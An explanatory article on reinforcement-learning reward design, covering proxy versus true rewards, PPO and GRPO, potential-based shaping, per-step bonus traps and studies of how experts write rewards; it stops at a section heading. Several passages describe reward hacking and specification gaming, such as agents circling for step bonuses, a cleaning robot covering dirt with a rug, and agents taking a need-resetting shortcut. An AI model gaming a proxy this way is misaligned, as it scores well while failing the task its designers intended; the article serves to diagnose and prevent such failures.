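# Reward-function design and the gap between proxy reward and task success in reinforcement learning

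## What do proxy reward, critic error and task success measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. In each case someone must first write a rule for what earns reward, and that rule usually stands in for a result that is harder to put into a formula. An agent can therefore collect a lot of reward without producing that result.

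### The agent and its two rewards

In a standard test problem, an agent moves on a small grid divided by a wall with a locked door. It must pick up a key on its side of the wall, open the door and reach a green goal square before time runs out. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object or operate the door. It receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it receives 0.82 for a success that takes a fifth of the allowed steps. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent receives nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door. A reward given only for the final result, like this one, is called sparse.

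Suppose the designer worries that the agent will never complete the whole sequence by chance, and so writes a dense reward, which also gives credit for intermediate steps. The agent receives 0.2 the first time it picks up the key, 0.3 the first time it opens the door, and 1 for reaching the goal.

At each step the agent is in some state s (where it stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open) and takes an action a. Its policy, written π, is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. An episode is one run from the start to the goal or the time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay:

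Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this task with γ = 0.99. With that discount factor, an agent that earns the key reward after ten steps, the door reward after twenty and the goal reward after thirty has a return of 0.2 × 0.904 + 0.3 × 0.818 + 1 × 0.740, or about 1.17. An agent that earns the key and door rewards at the same times but never reaches the goal has a return of about 0.43.

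A proxy reward is the rule a designer writes to stand in for what they want, and the agent trains on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to drive to a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths where it can. Alice considered only environments without lava, so her reward function gives lava arbitrary values, and the robot drives into it. Her reward function is a proxy for the true reward she intended, which would have penalised lava.

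For the key-and-door agent, let u be a true reward that equals 1 on the step when the agent reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. The expected returns of a policy under the two rewards are

J_proxy(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

J_true(π) = E[ u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … ]

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces. The second formula has no discount because this designer cares only whether the agent arrives. Each episode then adds up to 1 or 0, and J_true is simply the success rate. It is the true metric, and training does not touch it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) follows the usual protocol for studying the difference, which is to train an agent on the proxy and then evaluate it on the true reward.

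### The critic and one PPO update

A return of 1.17 does not by itself show which of the thirty moves earned it. Many algorithms deal with this by training a second network, the critic, to predict the return that the current policy will collect from a given state. Its prediction is V(s). If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, the advantage of the action is

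A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

that is, how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Say the agent stands at the locked door with the key, and the critic predicts 0.7. In one episode the agent opens the door, collects 0.3 at once and reaches the goal ten steps later, for a return of 1.20. The estimated advantage of opening the door is +0.5. In another episode it turns away and never comes back, and the estimated advantage of turning away is −0.7.

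*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of the most common algorithms that use these estimates. In each update, the current policy first runs for a fixed number of steps (512 in the grid experiments of Wang and colleagues) while the software records states, actions and rewards. The software uses these records to compute returns and uses the critic to help compute an advantage for every action taken. It then makes several passes over the same batch, which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as an inner loop that adjusts both networks. These passes adjust the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns. They also adjust the policy to make actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. The software then discards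 the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

PPO also limits how far one batch can push the policy. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from moving that ratio beyond 1 ± ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy opened the door with probability 0.30, the objective gives no further gain for raising that probability above 0.36 until new episodes are collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

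How much the advantage estimates depend on the critic is a matter of choice. The usual method comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the surprises from step t onwards, multiplying by γλ for each step of delay. With λ = 1 the sum collapses to the observed return minus V(sₜ). With λ = 0 only the first surprise remains, and everything beyond the next step rests on the critic's prediction. Lower values of λ give less noisy estimates, which is why people use them, but they bring in bias whenever the critic is wrong.

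*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, an algorithm for training language models without a critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer's advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58.

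There are practical reasons for dropping the critic. A language model's critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and it must predict the outcome at every token (a word or piece of a word), though usually only the last token receives a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping the critic removes one of three sets of model weights, but that GRPO often needs far more samples per question because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to that question.

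Training of this sort often includes a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a base policy, which is the model as it stood before optimisation against the proxy. In the PPO version the penalised reward is

r − β log( π(a|s) / π_base(a|s) )

so with β = 0.1, making a token twice as probable as it was under the base policy costs about 0.07 each time the model uses it. The aim is to keep the policy near behaviour on which the proxy is still a fair guide. GRPO in its standard form puts the penalty in the training loss and leaves the reward alone, and some recent work drops it altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. The original PPO paper also tried a KL penalty, but one that pulls towards the policy of the previous update. That restrains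 each step and does nothing to stop a long drift in one direction.

### What a training log can show

While an agent trains, the software periodically logs metrics, three of which concern how the reward relates to the task.

| Logged quantity | Question | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy return | How much of the written reward does the agent collect? | The proxy reward |
| Critic error | How well does the critic predict that return? | The proxy reward and the critic |
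| Success rate | How often does the agent do the task? | A separate test that the designer writes |

Critic error is usually a mean squared loss. Some logs show explained variance instead, which is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. GRPO has no critic, so its logs include neither measure.

Proxy return and critic error are both defined by the proxy reward, so neither directly measures success at the true task. The agent that opens the door in every episode and then wanders gets a return of 0.43 each time. A critic trained on those episodes learns to predict 0.43 from the start state, and its error there falls to zero, although the success rate is 0%. If the designer doubles the door bonus to 0.6, the same behaviour gives a return of 0.67. The critic's error jumps and then falls again as it learns the new return, while the success rate stays at 0%. Reaching the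 goal affects return and critic error only through the reward of 1 that the designer assigned to it. Without a separate success test, nobody could tell from the log whether this agent was failing or doing well on a task with smaller rewards.

### Three faults that look alike

When the success rate is low, the reward may specify the wrong task. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for Door Key on an 8×8 grid, and one of them gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent accumulated high reward by walking in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With γ = 0.99, 69 forward steps in a row have a discounted return just over 1.0, about the same as an immediate goal reward of 1. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more step rewards. Better exploration or a more accurate critic would only make the agent better at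 collecting reward for walking.

A correct reward, meaning one whose best-scoring policy does the task, can also be hard to learn from. Using the standard sparse reward, Wang and colleagues trained PPO for 3,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds. Success averaged 99.8% on a 5×5 grid and 2.3% on an 8×8 grid. The reward and algorithm were the same, but an untrained agent is much less likely to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal by chance on the larger grid. If it never reaches the goal, its return is 0 in every episode. The critic correctly predicts 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy has no direction in which to improve. Adding hand-written bonuses raised success on the 8×8 grid to 100%, so PPO could learn the task there. Farama Foundation suggests curiosity methods, which reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but with the one that Wang and colleagues tried,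 success on that grid stayed below 1% at all three bonus strengths.

The reward may also be correct and informative while the critic is poor. In the earlier example, the critic predicts 0.7 for the agent at the door. If the true value of the next state, with the door open, is 0.9, then with λ = 0 the advantage of opening the door is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.7, or +0.49. A critic trained on little data from the far room might predict only 0.2 for that state. The advantage would then be −0.20, and the update would make the agent less likely to open the door. With λ = 1 the estimate would be +0.50 whatever the critic predicted for the far room. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which still relies heavily on the critic when rewards are long delayed. A reward fifty steps away enters the estimate directly with a weight of 0.05, against 0.61 at λ = 1, and the critic has to supply the rest. Schulman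 and colleagues warn that bias can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

A success rate near zero fits all three cases, and a low proxy return fits both an uninformative reward and a poor critic. Rerunning with λ = 1 is one way to tell those two apart because it removes the bias from the critic, though the extra noise may itself slow learning.

A natural sign of a wrongly specified reward is high return with low success. Wang and colleagues automated this check by flagging any run whose mean reward is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 20%. They call the rule a heuristic and do not treat a flag as proof of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true metric. Their caution is justified because a sound reward can also trigger the flag. With the bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3, an agent that opens the door every time and reaches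 the goal in one episode out of ten collects 0.6 on average before discounting, at a success rate of 10%. The check would flag this agent, although it may only be partway through learning the task.

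## How does the way a reward is written change what the agent learns?

The bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door can change what each policy is worth, and so possibly which policy is best. They can also change how easily an algorithm finds a good policy. On the 8×8 grid, the reward for forward steps went wrong because of how it valued policies, and the standard sparse reward went wrong because it made a good policy hard to find.

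Many rewards share the same best policy but differ widely in how fast an agent learns from them. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) defines two properties of a redesigned reward. It has invariance if its best policies are also best under the original reward, and informativeness if it speeds up learning.

### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to make learning easier. Randløv and Alstrøm tried it in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short road. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A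 step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this eventually gives more reward than going to the goal.

The bonus fails because the agent keeps it after going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to take it back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the original reward,

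F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential on the road rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. The round trip gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

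The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not control its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

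The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that lacks this form, other than rescaling, may make a worse policy look best.

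For the key-and-door agent, a designer could set Φ to 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent holds the key, 0.5 once the door is open, and 0 when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198, and opening the door earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295. Each idle step with the door open gives a reward of −0.005. The final step gives 0.5, which is the goal reward of 1 minus the 0.5 drop in potential. An agent that picks up the key after ten steps, opens the door after twenty and reaches the goal after thirty has a shaped return of 0.740, exactly its return from the goal reward alone. If it opens the door but never finishes, its return is 0. With the plain bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3, it would be 0.43.

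### When the guarantee holds

The shaping reward F must use the same discount factor γ as the return, and the potential Φ must not depend on the action. If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when Φ takes the whole history of visited states as its input, so a designer can write ordered subgoals as a potential.

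Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that shaping is certain to preserve the ranking of policies only if they all start from the same distribution of states. Shaping subtracts 0.5 from the return of an episode that begins beyond the open door and nothing from one that begins without the key, so comparing their shaped returns would be misleading.

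The end of the episode is the easiest part to get wrong. If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not have shrunk to near zero, and it depends on where the agent is. Designers usually fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes episodes that a time limit cuts off. Suppose a designer gives the far room a potential of 2, stops episodes after 100 steps and forgets to set the potential to zero at the end. Standing in the far room until time runs out is then a better policy than reaching the goal after 40 steps, because it earns 2 × 0.366 = 0.73 instead of 0.67.

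Some designers accept this risk on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potential in place and gives up the guarantee to push the agent more strongly towards the goal.

Training software can also break the conditions under which reward shaping preserves the best policy. The classical proof assumes a fixed potential, whereas many recent methods learn one during training. Müller and Kudenko note that the best policy can still stay the same when the potential changes. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says a designer has to check the guarantee again when training reuses old experience, uses critics that learn from their own predictions, or normalises rewards.

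The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the reward to which the shaping is added. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt. The proxy counted cells that did not look dirty to a sensor, so covering dirt with a rug scored as well as removing it. The true metric counted deliveries to a bin. Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the robot towards dirt and then the bin, but this preserved the proxy's ranking of policies, which did not favour delivery. After 500 episodes on one fixed layout, the robot's policy scored 23 on the proxy and delivered nothing. A hand-written honest policy, run on 20 layouts, averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 deliveries.

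### The same best policy, learned faster or slower

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so any benefit must come from easier learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained this benefit for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step. An agent with shaping makes exactly the same corrections as an agent without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s), so shaping has the same effect as starting with better or worse estimates.

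Something similar holds for PPO. With shaping, the one-step surprise becomes

r + γ(V(s′) + Φ(s′)) − (V(s) + Φ(s))

which is what an unshaped agent would compute if its critic predicted Φ more in every state. While the critic is still untrained, picking up the key looks like a gain of 0.198 and PPO makes that action more likely. If the agent still never reaches the goal, the critic gradually learns that shaping takes everything back, and the gain disappears. With λ = 1 it never appears at all, because the sum cancels down to a term that is the same for every action. Shaping of this kind gives the agent a temporary push, and the agent has to find the goal before the push fades.

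Even a good potential can be of little use if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent on a 25×25 grid the best conceivable potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. Every optimal move then earns a shaped reward of zero, and every other move earns less. When the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, the agent performed well quickly, but its performance took much longer to stabilise. Starting them at 0.01 removed that delay.

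This happens because the agent compares each move's result with its existing value estimate. If every estimate starts at 1, an optimal move that earns 0 falls short of its estimate, and the agent has to try everything else before it returns to that move. If every estimate starts at −1, a bad move can exceed its estimate, so the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant to match the starting values, but the shift can't apply to end states, where the potential must be zero. Early in training, the shift can therefore make all endings, including the goal, look very good or very bad to the agent.

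The reward can also penalise very small improvements. In a state with potential 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 0.005 to earn a positive reward. A robot arm that moves towards its target more slowly than that is penalised on every step, although moving slowly is better than staying still.

An algorithm can also learn the wrong policy from a reward whose optimal policy is the right one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by the same team, in which PPO agents were rewarded for keeping simulated needs satisfied and had an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to take that action and stopped solving the task, even though doing so was optimal under that reward, so working out the optimal policy in advance would not have predicted the failure.

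### A bonus for every step

A simpler way to encourage an agent is to pay it a little for each step of some desirable activity, such as moving forward or staying upright. Call the bonus b, and let the goal pay R and end the episode. An agent that wanders for ever collects

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

One that reaches the goal after T steps collects T bonuses and then the goal reward:

b (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) + γᵀ R

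The two agents have identical rewards for the first T steps. From then on the wanderer has further bonuses worth γᵀ b/(1 − γ), and the finisher has γᵀ R. Wandering is therefore better exactly when

b > (1 − γ) R

The limit on the bonus doesn't depend on T, so the distance to the goal doesn't matter. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is 0.01. A bonus of 0.02 is only a fiftieth of the goal reward, but it makes wandering forever worth 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.0, while finishing after 30 steps is worth 0.52 in bonuses plus 0.74 for the goal, or about 1.26. If the designer lowers the bonus to 0.005, wandering forever is worth 0.5 and finishing after 30 steps is worth 0.87.

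The discount factor matters as much as the bonus. With γ = 0.9, the limit rises to 0.1 and the bonus of 0.02 becomes harmless, because wandering is worth 0.20 while finishing after 30 steps is worth 0.23. A designer who raises γ to give later rewards more weight also lowers the limit, which makes the agent more likely to learn to wander instead of reaching the goal.

A time limit helps a little, because an agent that finishes now gives up only the bonuses left in the episode. At 0.02 a step, those exceed 1 if at least 69 steps remain, but closer to the end finishing is the better choice. The best policy is then to collect bonuses for most of the episode and walk to the goal just before time runs out. That policy would have a perfect success rate, but an agent that never tries the goal won't discover it.

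Müller and Kudenko's analysis shows how a constant bonus differs from shaping. Adding b to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −b/(1 − γ), which is −2 in the example. Since the potential must return to zero at the end, a correct version would give the agent a further 2 on reaching the goal, to make up for the bonuses it will no longer receive. The plain bonus leaves out this final reward. With a penalty for every step, the same omission has the opposite effect and can make any quick ending attractive, including falling off a cliff.

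Teaching examples often have this structure. Slides from a Brown University (2024) course describe a bicycle agent rewarded for balancing and a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball. In both, the accumulated bonuses can outweigh the goal. A designer can make the same mistake with a sensible potential by rewarding its value at every step, whereas shaping rewards only improvement in it. If the far room has a value of 0.5, standing there forever is worth 50 under the first scheme and nothing extra under the second. Language models also make this mistake, and the rewards that one wrote for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* generally lack the potential-based form.

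### A bonus for each milestone

The bonuses for the key and the door are safer because the agent can collect each only once. After it has both, wandering adds nothing and reaching the goal still adds γᵀ R, so no bonus, however large, can make stopping there better than continuing to the goal.

The intermediate rewards do change the ranking of policies below the best one. An agent that takes the key after ten steps and opens the door after twenty, but never reaches the goal, has a return of 0.43. An agent that takes the key after 100 steps, opens the door after 150 and reaches the goal after 200 has a return of 0.27. Both the sparse reward and potential-based shaping would rank the agent that reaches the goal first. Although the best policy is unchanged, the difference can matter for an algorithm that improves gradually, because the agent may spend a long time perfecting its route to the door.

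Rewarding milestones that the agent does not need can also change the best policy. Suppose the grid contains a box, and the designer adds 0.1 to the sparse reward for opening it. If the detour delays the goal from step 30 to step 40, the discounted goal reward falls by 0.071, from 0.740 to 0.669. Opening the box at step 10 adds 0.090, so the best policy now includes the unnecessary detour.

The safety also depends on rewarding the agent only the first time the door opens. If the code gives 0.3 every time, and the agent can close the door again, opening and closing it forever yields a return of about 15. To prevent this, the program must record which milestones the agent has already reached, and the agent's observations should include that record so that its critic can predict the return. With the potential described earlier, no such loop increases the return, because opening the door adds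 0.295 and closing it subtracts 0.302.

The two designs are closely related. Without the γ in F and the reset at the end, the same potential would give exactly 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. Dropping those two details lets the agent keep the bonus, which gives it a longer-lasting incentive to reach the door but loses the guarantee.

### One reward under several algorithms

The ease of learning depends on the learner as well as the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a definition of the best reward, following Singh, Lewis and Barto's work from 2009, that makes this explicit:

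R* = the reward R that maximises E[ F( A(R) ) ]

Here A(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces by training on R in a given environment, and F is the designer's own score for that policy (unrelated to the shaping term F above). Because the formula includes A, the best reward may differ between algorithms.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of how much the way a reward is written matters. It uses a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. The true metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

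A reward function in this world is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The sparse reward that matches the true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues built candidate rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded those that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They ran Q-learning ten times on each reward, for 2,000 episodes per run, and ranked the rewards by the true metric summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting at a time and ranked the rewards again.

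They also compared PPO, Q-learning, A2C (which, like PPO, trains a policy and a critic) and DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) over 5,000 episodes on a smaller set of 107 rewards from human experts. The policy that maximized each of these rewards was the correct one for the task, at least when food and water were in adjacent corners.

They compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

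| Rewards ranked | Settings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

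Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two settings rank about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Even for PPO and A2C, which are closely related algorithms, the figure is only about 62.

The rows measure different effects. Changing γ can change which policy is best, as it did for the wandering agent, so some disagreement is expected there. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't change which policy is best, so disagreement in those rows reflects how easily each learner learns from each reward. With ten runs per reward, every ranking is also partly due to chance, which pulls τ towards zero, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better than the table suggests.

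Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it does better than an alternative under the settings its designer happened to use, but worse across a wider range of settings. Their most extreme example is the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which scored 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with DDQN but 107 with A2C, or about 46 steps per episode compared with 0.02.

They picked this pair because the difference was so large, and extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. Thirty further runs gave a range of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. These ranges still do not overlap, but their midpoints are about 139,000 and 15,000, a ratio of nine to one, down from more than two thousand to one.

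The best reward also differed between the two algorithms in five of the six pairs. The exception was PPO and A2C, for which the best of the 107 rewards was the plain sparse one. In this small world, an agent could reach the food by chance often enough to learn without any shaping.

### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four American research universities design reward functions. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates who had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received a $10 bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best.

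Almost all of the experts (97%) shaped the reward, although the sparse one would have worked. They tried about four rewards each. Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy directly, without learning, and comparing that policy's true score with that of the best policy under the sparse reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but in opposite corners only 47% did. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout, and changing the learning algorithm could not have fixed this.

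Of the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and whose rewards worked in the easy layout, 15 had a different problem, overfitting. One participant first tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but finally submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The much larger numbers may have contributed to the lower score, since a value network has to fit them.

The count of 15 depends on a rather generous test. A participant was counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000 points, or only four steps per episode, with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test also did not use the participant's own algorithm settings, so it can't distinguish a reward tuned closely to one algorithm from one that was simply a poor choice.

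Recordings of participants talking as they worked better explain the incorrect rewards. Most experts (83%) chose each state's reward by asking how good that state was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, being both was worst and should get −1, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. This expert's rewards were [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

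The agent adds these rewards up, so they can favor the wrong behavior even though they seem reasonable as a list of preferences. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart on a 4×4 grid, and the agent is lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, about 10 for ten steps of eating, and about −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty, for a total of about 3.7 in 28 steps. Staying at the water and drinking would have earned about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, which has a true score of zero. The 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty acts as a bonus for every step, and it is too large for the same reason that 0.02 was too large on the other grid.

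Only 30% of the experts mentioned reward accumulation. One of them observed that a positive reward for this state would keep the agent at the water, but still wrote a reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], that gives it 0.5. This function is correct when the corners are adjacent, but when they are opposite, the walk is so long that waiting at the water yields a higher return.

All of this evidence comes from one tiny world where designers had only four numbers to choose and everybody knew the true metric. Larger tasks give a designer more ways to go wrong, and there is usually no exact way to compute the best policy. But they might also give more obvious signs that something is wrong, and a team would normally have more than an hour to work.

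### Later tests on other tasks

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, taken or adapted from Booth and colleagues' collection. When they saw only the reward values, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they had a score for how well each reward function agreed with an expert's ranking of whole episodes, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

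In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had practitioners choose the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. The six who had the agreement score produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average. The five without it averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which suggests that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The groups are tiny, but this is some evidence that weights remain hard to choose outside a grid world, even after about 50 adjustments, the average for people without the score.

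In both studies, people are asked to think about whole episodes, which the experts in Hungry Thirsty mostly failed to do. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) applies the same idea in a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists measurable outcomes and judges which of two episodes is better. The procedure uses these judgments to find weights for the outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to assign a number to any single state.

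Newer evidence also suggests that a reward's success depends on the algorithm. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote 12 rewards in a short time for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The paper compared PPO with HEPO, which requires the policy to keep improving on the task reward. It found that policies trained with HEPO on hastily written rewards could beat policies trained on carefully engineered ones, though the hastily written rewards might have looked useless in a test with a single algorithm.

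*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports how much success rates can differ between reward functions when the algorithm stays the same. A language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot button-pressing task, and PPO trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The paper also tested 30 ways of improving the reward-design procedure across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped.

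None of these follow-ups ranked thousands of rewards on a larger task, so the near-zero correlations still come only from Hungry Thirsty. Booth and colleagues' advice does not depend on the exact figures. They recommend writing two versions of the reward, a fixed one that defines the task for evaluation and one for training that the designer may tune along with the learning rate.

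## Why can similar reward curves hide different success rates?

A reward curve shows the mean return of recent episodes during training. That mean includes failed episodes, which can still collect a lot of reward when the reward is dense. An agent that often succeeds can therefore have a similar curve to one that succeeds less often but collects a lot of reward when it fails.

### One average, many success rates

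Take a batch of episodes. Let p be the share that succeed, S the mean return of the successful episodes and F the mean return of the failures. The average proxy return M is then

M = p S + (1 − p) F

This holds for any reward, with or without discounting, because it only splits an average into two groups. Solving for the success rate gives

p = (M − F) / (S − F)

as long as S and F differ. The curve supplies M, so it fixes p only for someone who also knows S and F. It tracks changes in p only if S and F stay the same while the policy changes. Measuring them means labelling each episode as a success or a failure, and anyone who has done that can count the successes directly (provided the success test itself is sound).

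Suppose that reaching the goal earns a total reward of 1, stopping at the closed door earns 0.6, any other failure earns nothing, and there is no discounting. A policy that reaches the goal in 60% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. A policy that stops at the door in every episode also averages 0.60, but its success rate is 0%. Any success rate between 0% and 60% is possible with the same average. For example, if half of the failures end at the door and the rest earn nothing, failures earn 0.3 on average, and an overall average of 0.60 means a success rate of 43%.

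The curve is more informative near the top. No failure here can earn more than 0.6, so an average reward of 0.9 means the success rate is between 75% and 90%. Giving less credit for partial progress also narrows the range. If the credit for the door were only 0.1, an average of 0.60 would put the success rate between 56% and 60%. A designer who wants the curve to indicate the success rate should keep the reward for the best possible failure well below the reward for success, though a smaller credit may also help the agent less in learning.

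The same ambiguity affects changes over time. A curve that climbs from 0 to 0.6 may show an agent learning to reach the goal or only the door. If an agent switches from always stopping at the door to reaching the goal 60% of the time and otherwise earning nothing, its curve stays flat while its success rate rises from 0 to 60%. The curve can even rise while the success rate falls, if the agent gains more reward from failed episodes than it loses by succeeding less often.

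A sparse reward only partly solves this problem. In the standard key-and-door task, every failure earns 0, but faster successes earn more than slower ones. An average reward of 0.45 could come from an agent that always succeeds after 61% of the allowed steps, or from one that succeeds half the time after 11% of them.

### Different curves, equal success
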